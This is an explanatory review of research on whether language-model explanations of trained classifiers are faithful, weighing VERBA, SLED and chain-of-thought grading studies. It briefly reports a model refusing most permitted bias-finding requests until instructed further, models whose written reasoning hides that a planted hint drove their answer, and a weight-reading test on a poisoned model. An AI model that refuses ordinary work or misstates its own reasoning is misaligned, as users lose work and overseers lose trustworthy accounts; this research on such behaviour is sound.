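# Whether natural-language explanations of learned models stay faithful for deep neural networks

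## What it means for a description of a trained model to be faithful

Engineers build a model by fitting it to data, so nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Researchers have therefore begun to ask language models to describe in plain words what a trained model does, how it works inside, or how it differs from a similar one. Such a description is faithful if it is accurate about the model, whether or not it sounds convincing. Some of the clearest tests of faithfulness used very small models, and researchers dispute how far the results apply to deep neural networks, the kind behind current AI systems.

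*VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) includes a pair of small models that grade cars. Each model takes six facts about a car (purchase price, maintenance price, doors, seats, luggage space and safety) and returns one of four grades, from unacceptable to very good. Their accuracy differs by at most five percentage points, but they grade 20% to 25% of the cars differently. The researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet a sample of cars with both models' grades, and it wrote that Model 2 "tends to be more lenient in its classifications".

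Claude wrote that the two models differed most on very safe cars with low or medium prices. Gemini 2.0 Flash, describing the same pair, wrote that Model 2 was more lenient toward cars with high maintenance prices. Both accounts could be partly right, but they read equally well, so someone choosing between the models could not tell from the wording which account to trust.

Pairs like this are common. Two models can disagree about an input only if at least one of them is wrong about it, so their disagreement rate can be as high as the sum of their error rates. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) studied records used to predict whether people would be rearrested. The best model of its type was wrong 32.7% of the time, so a model one percentage point worse could disagree with it on up to about 66% of people. Among the models they found within that margin,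 the one that differed most from the best model disagreed with it on about 17% of people.

### What a description can be about

A description may concern a single prediction, such as that the model rated this car "good" because it is cheap and safe. It may concern the model's overall behaviour, such as that it never rates a car with low safety above "unacceptable". *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard labels "local" for explanations of the first kind and "global" for the second. A description may also concern the model's internal computation, such as that it checks safety and then price, or the difference between two models, as Claude's sentence does.

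A description that is right about one of these may be wrong about the others. Model 2 can be "more lenient" whether both models are harsh or both are generous. A good explanation of one car's grade may fail on the next car. An account of the order in which a model checks things can be wrong even if it leads to the correct grade every time.

### From straight lines to transformers

How much there is to describe depends on the type of model. A toy problem from Marx and colleagues illustrates the basic types well. It has 100 points and two yes-or-no features, with 25 points at each of the four combinations. The correct label is "plus" when exactly one of the features is present, a rule called exclusive or (XOR).

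A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "plus" if the total passes a threshold. The best linear model for the rearrest data, for example, subtracts 16.4 from the total for anyone aged 46 or over and adds 16.4 for two or more prior offences. Logistic regression is a linear model that also converts the total into a probability. A model's decision boundary is the border in the space of possible inputs where its output changes. For a linear model with two features, the boundary is a straight line, and no straight line separates the two plus corners of the XOR problem from the two minus corners. A linear model can therefore classify at most 75 of the 100 points correctly. Four models reach that score, each wrong at a different corner, and any two of them disagree on 50 points.

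A nonlinear model's boundary can bend. A decision tree, the type of model in the car example, tests one feature at a time. It solves XOR completely by testing whether the first feature is present and then whether the second is, and anyone can print the tree and follow its branches.

A multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network that passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and applies a nonlinear function to the result, for example by turning negative totals into zero. Without the nonlinear function, the layers together would be equivalent to one linear model. Depth is the number of layers, and a layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for a given input.

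Most language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation for every token at every layer. A mechanism called attention lets the activation at one token depend on the activations at others. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of data. Someone may then want a description of how the fine-tuned model differs from the original.

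A transformer's weights explain very little on their own, and its activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers. A common tool for interpreting the activations is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and name each one by looking at the texts in which it is active. The name is a short description of the feature that may or may not be faithful.

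### Faithful, plausible, simulatable

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the usual definition of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. It distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps both terms and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do.

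Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind each output, but in fact highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs explained by punctuation and make better decisions, though every highlight is false by design. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong on some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and kinds of input.

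Simulatability is easier to measure. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) defines a model as simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Hase and Bansal tested 32 trained undergraduates in two ways. In forward simulation, the students studied examples and then predicted the model's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with its output and predicted the model's output for an edited version. The students first made predictions without explanations to provide a baseline. Half of the test items were ones the model got wrong, so that guessing the true answer would not help.

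Most of the five explanation methods made no clear difference to how well students predicted the model's outputs. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one input, raised their accuracy on tabular data by about 11 points from a baseline of 71%. A method that showed the most similar known case added about 10 points in the counterfactual test. A combination of methods got some of the best ratings from the students but did not clearly help them. Ratings also did not predict how much an explanation helped with counterfactuals. So an explanation can be plausible without improving simulatability, even though both qualities depend on a human reader.

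### The explainer and the predictor

Tests with people are slow, and most recent work uses language models instead. An explainer model receives evidence about the model under study and writes a description of it. A predictor model then uses the description to predict that model's outputs on new inputs, and the researchers score the predictions. Doda and colleagues use a version for pairs of models, in which the predictor also sees one model's outputs and predicts the other's. They run this test in both directions and average the results.

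The score needs care. Suppose two models disagree on a share *d* of inputs. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − *d*) × match accuracy + *d* × mismatch accuracy,

where match accuracy covers the inputs on which the models agree and mismatch accuracy those on which they differ. A predictor that ignores the description and copies the known model's output gets every agreement right and every disagreement wrong, for a total of 1 − *d*. With the car models that is 75% to 80%. Mismatch accuracy exposes the copying, but it has a loophole of its own: if there are only two possible outputs, a predictor that always answers the opposite gets 100% on the mismatches. The two figures only make sense together.

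A predictor can sometimes match a model's outputs without copying or relying on a description of the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied text classifiers, such as one that sorts biographies by profession. Half of the test cases were errors by the classifier, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. Predictors that were given only the class names, with no explanation or examples, scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both.

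Explanations added little to what the predictor could already do on its own. On a task with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as a concept for dentists and counted it as evidence against that class. Another gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". The two methods had identical average scores. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", a dummy explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for scored highest. Real explanations helped most clearly on a hard task that the predictor could not solve on its own, telling apart emotions such as anger and annoyance.

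### Same outputs, different mechanisms

If the predictor uses the description and gets everything right, the description is behaviourally accurate, meaning that it is correct about what the model does. It may still be mechanistically inaccurate, meaning that it is wrong about how the model does it. For example, two networks can compute XOR in different ways. Network A has one hidden unit that is on when at least one feature is present and another that is on when both are, and it answers "plus" when the first unit is on and the second is off. Network B has one hidden unit that is on when only the first feature is present and another that is on when only the second is, and it answers "plus" when one of these units is on.

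| Input | Network A: "either", "both" | Network B: "only first", "only second" | Output of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | minus |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | plus |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | plus |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | minus |

A description of A's mechanism would predict B's outputs perfectly and still be false of B. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Networks A and B are a counterexample, though their activations do differ when both features are present. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) quantifies a similar case, in which a network with feedback loops and a plain chain of units have identical input-output behaviour at the moment of measurement. Testing inputs and outputs at that moment cannot distinguish the two, however many trials are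 run, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

The same gap appears in working language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the findings. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to estimate the sum and another, in parallel, to compute the last digit. When asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the one. That explanation predicts the model's answer whenever the answer is correct, but it misdescribes how the model adds.

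Examining a model's internals does not always single out one account, either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on XOR, with two hidden layers of three units, and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own, and each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Widening the layers from two units to five raised the median number of readings per network from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once lowered the count, which may be encouraging for language models, though nobody can run the full search on one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that comparing individual circuits and readings is ill-defined, and instead examines when two readings are equivalent.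 Having many valid accounts may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or steer a model, but it should matter to someone who wants to know what the model is computing.

### The grader changes the score

Faithfulness scores also depend on who does the marking. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined chains of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. He planted hints towards wrong answers in exam questions and collected 10,276 cases in which one of 12 models switched to the hinted answer. A chain of thought counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint as a factor. Three automatic graders marked the same texts:

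- A list of 38 search patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- The same patterns, backed up by a vote of three language models wherever no pattern matched, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an acknowledgement. A model may write that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The search patterns count this as faithful because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. For flattering hints like this one, the faithfulness rate was 97.3% with the patterns and the vote, and 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. The ranking of models also depended on the grader, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under the other.

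Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to decide between them, but the stricter one seems closer to the definition of faithfulness. These cases are in the sample because the model switched to the hinted answer, so an explanation that credits independent analysis is doubtful. None of the graders examined the model's computation.

### Does accuracy fall with depth?

The deepest models Doda and colleagues studied were perceptrons with one hidden layer. They expect their approach to extend to deep networks, especially if the explainer also receives information about the model's internals. Whether it does depends on whether descriptions become less accurate as models get deeper and, if so, why.

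Explanations may score lower on deep networks because the model's behaviour is too intricate for any short text to describe. The explainer may also see too little of that behaviour. The six features of the car data allow 1,728 combinations, and the dataset has 1,728 rows, so a complete record of how a car model behaves would fit in a spreadsheet. No sample of prompts covers a language model's behaviour nearly as fully. The test itself could also produce a fall in accuracy or hide one. For example, a predictor that already knows the task can score well on a deep text classifier even when the description is useless. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and a single accuracy figure is not enough to identify which one is responsible.

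## Descriptions of how small tabular classifiers differ

The two car-grading models are one pair from a larger experiment, in which Doda and colleagues had language models describe the differences between many pairs of small classifiers, some linear and some nonlinear. They concluded that nonlinear models are harder to describe but that the descriptions are still reasonably accurate. Both claims matter for deep networks, which are far more nonlinear than any classifier in the experiment, but the published scores support them less well than the paper suggests.

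### Making the pairs and describing them

Doda and colleagues trained logistic regressions, decision trees and perceptrons with one hidden layer on each of three public datasets. Blood lists four facts about each donor to a transfusion service, such as the months since the last donation, and the task is to predict whether the donor gave blood in a particular month. Diabetes has eight measurements per patient, including glucose, body mass index and age, and the task is to predict a diagnosis. Car is the dataset with six features and four grades.

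They needed pairs of models that performed about equally well but behaved differently, so they added random noise to trained models. In a perceptron, they multiplied every weight by one plus a random number centred on zero. In a tree, they changed the training settings and then multiplied the thresholds in the same way, so that a test for age above 40 might become a test for age above 46. They adjusted the noise until the two models disagreed on 15–20%, 20–25% or 25–30% of inputs, and kept a pair only if the accuracies were within five percentage points of each other.

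GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 served as explainers. Each received the feature names, a sample of inputs with both classifiers' outputs, and instructions to describe the numerical ranges in which the classifiers diverged without quoting individual rows. The predictor, Llama 3.3 70B, then used each description to predict one classifier's outputs from the other's, in both directions.

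The published excerpts include descriptions by Claude and GPT-4o of the same pair of logistic regressions on the Blood dataset. The two descriptions contradict each other about overlapping regions of the input space. Claude wrote that Model 1 predicts a donation there and Model 2 does not, while GPT-4o wrote that Model 2 is more likely to predict a donation. The numbers of months and donations in this region are also negative, which is impossible for a real donor.

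### What an accuracy of 80% is worth

The paper's headline result is an overall accuracy of up to 80% for pairs of decision trees that disagree on 20–25% of inputs. Copying the known model's output would score 75–80% on the same pairs. Doda and colleagues compare their scores with random guessing, but they don't report this copying baseline or a run in which the predictor had no description.

A description beats copying only if the predictor gains more on the disagreements than it loses on the agreements. If the models disagree on a share *d* of inputs,

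gain over copying = *d* × mismatch accuracy − (1 − *d*) × (1 − match accuracy).

At a disagreement rate of 22.5%, agreements outnumber disagreements by more than three to one, so even a modest error rate on the agreements can cancel the gain on the disagreements. The perceptrons on Car are the worst case. Out of 1,000 cars, the two models would grade 225 differently. Averaged over the four explainers, the predictor got 52% of the disagreements right, or 117 cars that copying would have missed, but it got 32% of the agreements wrong, or 248 cars. Ignoring the descriptions and copying would have gotten 131 more cars right.

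The table gives overall accuracy and then mismatch accuracy for pairs in the 20–25% band, averaged over the four explainers.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 77% / 68% | 79% / 63% | 81% / 64% |
| Diabetes | 78% / 58% | 79% / 53% | 79% / 56% |
| Car | 73% / 53% | 71% / 56% | 64% / 52% |

Only the perceptrons on Blood score above the copying range, and only by about one point. All three Car scores are below it.

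The descriptions may have done better on Diabetes trees than the figures suggest. Match accuracy there was 91%, and the three scores are consistent only if the models disagreed on about 32% of the test inputs, well outside the stated band. In that case copying would score 68%, and the descriptions would score 11 points higher. If the stated band is right, at least one of the scores is wrong.

In a two-class task, any predictor that ignores both the description and the known model's output has a mismatch accuracy of exactly 50%, however much it knows about diabetes or blood donation. When the two models disagree, one outputs yes and the other no. A predictor that uses only the input gives the same answer for both models, so when each is predicted in turn, it is right once and wrong once. On Car, which has four grades, such a predictor scores at most 50%, because its answer can match only one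 of the two models and may match neither. Using random guessing, which scores 25%, as the baseline for Car makes the results look much stronger than they are.

By this standard, the Blood descriptions were informative, with scores of 63–68% on the mismatches. The averages on Diabetes and Car were only 2 to 8 points above 50%. Individual mismatch scores often had error margins of 5 to 15 points, so many of the results on those two datasets are compatible with a useless description.

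A predictor could also beat 50% without a description, for example by guessing that two similar models disagree mainly on borderline inputs and switching the known answer on those. Only a run without descriptions would show how much accuracy is possible this way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes such a run in a study of language models that explain their own predictions. When the subject was the small model Qwen 3 1.7B, predictors averaged 66.2% without its explanations and 71.5% with them, so the explanations added only about five points.

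Another trivial strategy is to always give the more common answer, which is right for 76.2% of the people in Blood and 65.1% in Diabetes, according to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026). If the described models give the common answer about as often as it occurs in the data, always answering "no donation" would get about 76% overall on Blood, where the descriptions got 77–81%. It would still get only 50% on the mismatches, so it cannot explain the better Blood results.

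Doda and colleagues also report that accuracy fell when the models disagreed more, and attribute this to greater complexity. Averaged over all datasets and model types, overall accuracy was about 76% in the two lower bands of disagreement and 72% in the highest. The copying baseline fell by ten points over the same range, from 80–85% to 70–75%. Mismatch accuracy was 61%, 58% and 58% from the lowest band to the highest. So there is little sign that the descriptions themselves got worse.

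### Were nonlinear models harder to describe?

Doda and colleagues write that trees were harder to describe than logistic regressions because trees have nonlinear decision boundaries, and that perceptrons were harder still. But overall accuracy falls in that order only on Car, from 73% for regressions to 71% for trees and 64% for perceptrons. It hardly changes on Diabetes, and it rises on Blood.

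Even the Car result depends on how often the paired models disagree. Among pairs that disagree on 15–20% of inputs, the Car perceptrons averaged 70% and the other two types 67%. Over all three datasets and all three disagreement bands, regressions averaged 74%, trees 75% and perceptrons 74%. The corresponding mismatch accuracies were 60%, 58% and 59%.

In the 20–25% band on Car, the overall accuracy ranges for regressions and perceptrons overlap for three of the four explainers, so the error margins do not support the claim. The exception is Claude, whose accuracy dropped from 75 ± 5% on regressions to 60 ± 8% on perceptrons. Data this noisy could easily hide a real effect of a few points, but the paper does not establish one.

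The format of the descriptions may have favoured the trees. The prompt specified ranges of feature values, which is how a tree divides its inputs. Two logistic regressions give different predictions in the wedge between their slanted boundaries, which is hard to describe with a separate range for each feature. Although a linear model has a simpler formula, the differences between two linear models are not necessarily easier to put into words.

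The best support for the claim comes from a side experiment on Blood. Doda and colleagues trained one model on the original records and the other on a copy in which they had reversed the sign of a random quarter of the values for months since the last donation. Average mismatch accuracy was 83% for logistic regressions, 66% for trees and 64% for perceptrons. A plausible reason is that a logistic regression has a single weight for that feature, so corrupting the feature may change the model in a way that one sentence can cover. In a tree or a perceptron, the effect of the same corruption can vary from donor to donor.

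The comparison is imperfect, though, because the scores imply that the regressions disagreed on roughly 40% of donors and the other pairs on only about 10%. A large difference is probably easier to spot than a small one. At 10% disagreement, copying would score about 90% overall, higher than the 81–82% for the descriptions of trees and perceptrons. The published table also contains at least one error. It gives GPT-4o's descriptions of the regressions 75% on matches, 82% on mismatches and 70% overall, but an overall score has to lie between the other two.

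Language models can fail at this kind of task even when the boundary is easy to draw. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) gave a language model 20 datasets with two features each and asked it to predict labels and state the rule it was using. The predictions and the stated rule both matched the data on six datasets. On four others, the predictions were largely right but the stated rule implied a different boundary, and on the remaining ten neither was right. The model was describing its own rule rather than another model's, but both tasks require turning a table of examples into a sentence about a boundary.

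*From Numbers to Narratives* reports that language models often omit critical conditions when simply asked to summarise how two models differ, and that non-experts cannot easily tell. It proposes rewriting the explanation repeatedly, scoring each version on how completely it covers the observed differences and how much it conveys for its length. Malladi (2025), in *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs*, gives the explainer better evidence than a sample of ordinary data by using gradient-based optimisation to create inputs that bring out the differences.

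### An earlier test with single predictions

Two years before VERBA, Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) studied a narrower question in *In-Context Explainers*. They asked GPT-4 which features had most influenced a single prediction by a linear or nonlinear model. GPT-4 received 16 slightly altered copies of the input, with the resulting changes in the model's output. The features had labels such as A, B and C, which kept GPT-4 from using prior knowledge of credit or crime. The more successful of two prompts told GPT-4 to rate the features one at a time.

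The models being explained were a logistic regression and a network with three hidden layers, and a later version of the paper added a network with six. The regression's weights determine which features matter most, so GPT-4's lists of those features could be checked. They overlapped with the correct lists by 88% on Blood, 76% on a dataset about criminal defendants, 65% on credit card defaults and 67% on incomes. Random lists scored 50% on Blood and 31% on the defendants. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one input, scored close to 100% on all four datasets, though by default it used 1,000 altered copies of that input.

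A network has no such key, so Kroeger and colleagues nudged the features that GPT-4 had named and measured how far the network's predicted probability moved. They compared this with the effect of nudging the features picked by gradients, which come directly from the model's equations. Nudging GPT-4's features moved the prediction 95–98% as far for the regressions (average 96%) and 90–98% as far for the three-layer networks (average 94%). The gap between the two model types was largest on the Blood dataset, where the network's shortfall was within the standard error. The results for the six-layer network looked similar.

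The nonlinear models were hardly any harder for the explainer, but the test made the task easy. All the altered copies were close to the original input, and a curved boundary is nearly straight over a short distance. The prompting method relies on this, since it assumes that the model is approximately linear around each input. An explainer describing a network's overall behaviour can't rely on that assumption.

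The study also found that, with the less detailed prompt, GPT-4 correctly named the regression's most important feature for only 1% of the defendants, compared with 13% for random choice. Several features were almost equally important, and GPT-4 tended to list such features in alphabetical order, which a reader would have no reason to suspect.

### Giving the explainer rules or weights

In another set of runs, Doda and colleagues gave the explainers information about the models' internals as well as the sample. This was the weights for a logistic regression, the printed rules for a tree, and the network's layout and all its weights for a perceptron. The table shows the resulting change in overall accuracy and then in mismatch accuracy, in percentage points, for pairs in the 20–25% band.

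| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | +2 / +1 | +8 / +10 | +3 / +1 |
| Diabetes | +1 / +1 | +11 / +24 | +2 / +5 |
| Car | +1 / +1 | +12 / +12 | +2 / +14 |

Average overall accuracy was much higher when the explainer had the trees' rules, reaching 87% on Blood, 90% on Diabetes and 83% on Car. These are the only results in the paper that are above the copying range on all three datasets, and they show that an explainer with suitable evidence can accurately describe a nonlinear model.

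A decision tree's rules are already close to a description. An explainer that has both trees can look for where their branches lead to different answers and report the thresholds, which a predictor can apply by comparing numbers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying rules into the description. Copied rules would still help someone choose between the models, but they would give little evidence about whether the explainer could have worked the rules out itself.

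To find out from their weights where two logistic regressions disagree, the explainer must calculate which inputs put the two models' weighted sums on opposite sides of the threshold. With a perceptron, it must also follow each input through the hidden units, where the effect of one weight depends on the values of the others. None of VERBA's explainers had a calculator. Doda and colleagues suggest that the regressions were too simple for the weights to add much and that the perceptrons were too opaque.

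The 14-point rise for the Car perceptrons looks like an exception. Match accuracy fell from 68% to 66% in the same runs, and since most cars are matches, overall accuracy hardly changed. The weights may have helped the explainers find where the models differ, or the new descriptions may just have made the predictor more likely to predict a difference.

More recent work suggests that the explainers lacked calculation. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In most of the networks, they planted one extra relationship, such as a risk that starts to rise only when a laboratory value exceeds 6, or only when two values are both high. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than any of VERBA's explainers, had to explain each network and write a simple formula that imitated it. A run succeeded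 if the formula contained the planted relationship with the right sign and at least half its strength.

Without tools, Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found the threshold in all three runs but the interaction between two values in only one. In the failed runs, Astra wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. It had worked out how risk changes around one typical patient and applied the same slopes to everyone. The slopes were correct for that patient but described the whole network poorly.

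Astra succeeded in all 39 runs when it had a tool for running calculations. The networks had up to 38,401 weights, and six of the runs were on networks with three hidden layers. Astra did just as well when the tool let it query the network's predictions but hid the weights. Being able to query the network gave it a large advantage over VERBA's explainers, which had a fixed sample and could not test a guess on new inputs.

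Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so the network underestimated the risk for that group. With the calculation tool, Astra identified the group in all six runs. It had declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair such distortions when it had no tools and only a one-sentence system instruction. It often argued that a distortion cannot be identified without a reference. Adding a paragraph of instructions that told it to choose a sensible reference and continue eliminated the refusals. Comparing two models avoids the problem because each model serves as the reference for the other.

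An explainer that cannot calculate may rely on what it already knows instead. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, without any tools. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of pictures of vehicles and animals. Claude correctly found that the last layer's weights divided the ten outputs into two groups. When Ahmed rearranged the outputs, Claude still found the groups but named the classes by their usual order, and every class pair it interpreted was wrong. It also named CIFAR-10 as the dataset for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. Claude's arithmetic was mostly sound, but a reader of the descriptions alone could not tell which parts came from the weights.

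*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found a similar limit. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could almost always tell from the weights which game a small network played. Their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, which shows that they were using the weights. Astra also picked out a small language model that had been poisoned during training in all 10 runs. However, it never described the malicious behaviour or found what triggered it, which suggests that recognising an unusual model is easier than explaining what it does.

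An explainer trained specifically to read weights still has trouble with calculation. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model to work out the outputs of a small transformer from its weights. On layers that add their result to their input, accuracy stalled at about 45%. A classifier that used only the input, without the layer's weights, scored 45.1%, so the explainer had apparently learned little more than the equivalent of copying. The paper concludes that the difficulty lies in combining the steps of the computation, and its later system uses ordinary code for some of those steps.

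Doda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test deeper networks. For these, they propose giving the explainer the output of interpretability tools, and they expect the choice of tool to be crucial.

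## Descriptions built from inputs on which two classifiers disagree

VERBA's explainers worked from ordinary samples of data, in which the two models agreed on most rows. In *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning*, Malladi, Menon and colleagues (2025) instead search for inputs on which the models disagree and write the description from those, using a method called SLED. They tested it on small tabular models and on deep text classifiers, so their study should show whether differences between deep networks are harder to describe.

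Researchers searched for inputs on which classifiers disagree before they tried to describe those inputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used the search to test similar deep networks against each other without labeling the inputs by hand. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) applied the idea to networks as models of human vision, for example by creating an image that one network classified as a 7 and another as a 3. Both projects produced test inputs rather than written descriptions.

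### How SLED finds its examples

SLED needs two classifiers for the same task, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and ten real inputs. It starts from a random input *s* and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce

*L* = α · CE(*f*₁(*s*), *f*₂(*s*)) + β · *d*(*s*).

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when *f*₂ gives a low probability to answers to which *f*₁ gives a high one. The last term, *d*(*s*), is the distance from *s* to the ten real inputs, adjusted for how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The classifiers stay fixed. At each step, SLED uses the gradient, which gives the effect on *L* of a small change in each feature, to move *s* in the direction that lowers *L*.

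With α = 1, minimizing *L* lowers the cross-entropy, so the search finds inputs on which the models agree. With α = −1, minimizing *L* raises the cross-entropy, so the search finds inputs on which they disagree. The value of β is 10 while *s* is unrealistic, meaning that its distance from the real inputs is more than one standard deviation above their own average distance, and 0.05 once *s* is closer. The paper's pseudocode reverses these two values by mistake, but its text and table of settings both give them as stated here.

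SLED collects 30 inputs on which two classifiers disagree and 30 on which they agree. GPT-4o then describes the patterns that separate the two sets. The prompt and the published samples include the inputs but not the classifiers' answers, so the descriptions cover which kinds of input the classifiers disagree on, but not how their answers differ. A buyer could not learn from them which of two car-grading models is more lenient.

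One of the tabular tasks gives the weight and distance on each side of a balance scale, all from 1 to 5, and asks which way the scale tips. According to one SLED description, two models disagree when both distances are between 1 and 4 and at least one weight is 3 or less. The same description says they agree when one side has both numbers at 4 or 5, or when any number is 1 or 5, with a vague proviso about "a clear dominance or balance". Without the proviso, the condition for disagreement covers 336 of the 625 possible inputs, and 276 of those also meet the condition for agreement, so a predictor has to guess which condition to follow for them.

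### From numbers back to sentences

SLED needs extra steps for text, because small adjustments can't turn one word into another. A text classifier first converts its input into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and SLED adjusts those.

Different classifiers use different embeddings, so SLED fits an affine map *A* (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from the embeddings of *f*₁ to those of *f*₂. The search compares *f*₁(*s*) with *f*₂(*A*(*s*)). Malladi and colleagues required the map to explain at least 85% of the variation on average, but a search for large disagreements may favor points where the map is inaccurate. At such a point, *f*₂ receives a distorted version of the input, and the disagreement might not occur on any real sentence.

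The search ends with an embedding, which people cannot read. To get a sentence, SLED prompts GPT-4.1 to list at least ten kinds of input for the task and write 50 examples of each. It then replaces each embedding with the sentence whose embedding is most similar. Ten kinds give only 500 sentences to choose from, so the closest one may not be very similar. The classifiers may give that sentence the same label even though they disagreed on the original embedding, and the published algorithm does not run them again to check.

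GPT-4.1's list may also influence the description. For hate speech, the paper's example input types include sarcastic or ambiguous statements, and according to the resulting description, the models disagree on "frustration, sarcasm, or ironic criticism". For film reviews, according to one description, the models disagree on extreme praise and harsh criticism but agree on balanced reviews, which is surprising because one-sided reviews should be the easiest to classify. This pattern could be real or a product of the lookup, and running both classifiers on a few dozen one-sided reviews would help determine which.

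Some methods avoid the embeddings. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) found disagreements between language models by selecting sentences from a corpus or gradually editing real ones, so the result is always a sentence that can be given to both models. Even genuine disagreements can be trivial, though. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) examined the points where two text-generating models differed most and found mainly differences in formatting.

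### Familiar samples and unseen inputs

GPT-4o also served as the predictor. It received a description and an input, and predicted whether the two models would agree. Malladi and colleagues report two scores:

- "Faithfulness" is the predictor's accuracy on the same synthetic samples that the explainer used to write the description.
- Simulatability is its accuracy on unseen real inputs, half of them agreements and half disagreements.

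This is a narrow sense of faithfulness, labeled the own-sample score in the table below. Simulatability is the stronger test. Because the unseen inputs are balanced, always predicting agreement scores 0.5, so nothing like VERBA's copying baseline can inflate the result.

For tabular data, the baselines were three older methods for explaining single models. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a local linear model. *Anchors* (2018), by the same researchers, finds if-then rules. MaNtLE, from Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023), is a language model that writes one-sentence descriptions of classifiers. For text, the baseline was an explainer with access to all the training data.

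| Tasks | Method | Own samples | Unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tabular | SLED | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| | MaNtLE, best variant | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| | LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| | Anchors | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Three text | SLED | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| | Explainer with training data | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The abstract's claim that the descriptions are "18–24% more faithful than the strongest baselines" refers to percentage points on the own-sample score (0.77 against 0.59 and 0.76 against 0.52). On unseen inputs, the gains are 10 points for text and 22 for tables. The text baseline may be weaker than reported, because the plain averages of its three task scores are 0.56 and 0.52. On sentiment analysis, it scored 0.38 on unseen inputs, worse than guessing.

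A description can score highly on the samples it was written from without capturing any general pattern. Malladi and colleagues found very high scores of this kind with as few as five samples, and suggest that the explainer was describing each sample individually. A predictor tested on those same samples only has to recognise them.

A pattern that fits the samples may also be accidental. The appendix lists 20 synthetic wines, and the models disagree on ten of them. All ten have more than 13 units of residual sugar, as do two of the others. A description that used only that threshold would score 90% on these wines, whether or not sugar matters for real ones. Across all wine-quality runs, SLED averaged 0.97 on its own samples and 0.61 on unseen wines. A stronger explainer, GPT-4.1, raised the average own-sample score across the tabular tasks from 0.76 to 0.85, but raised simulatability only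 from 0.72 to 0.74.

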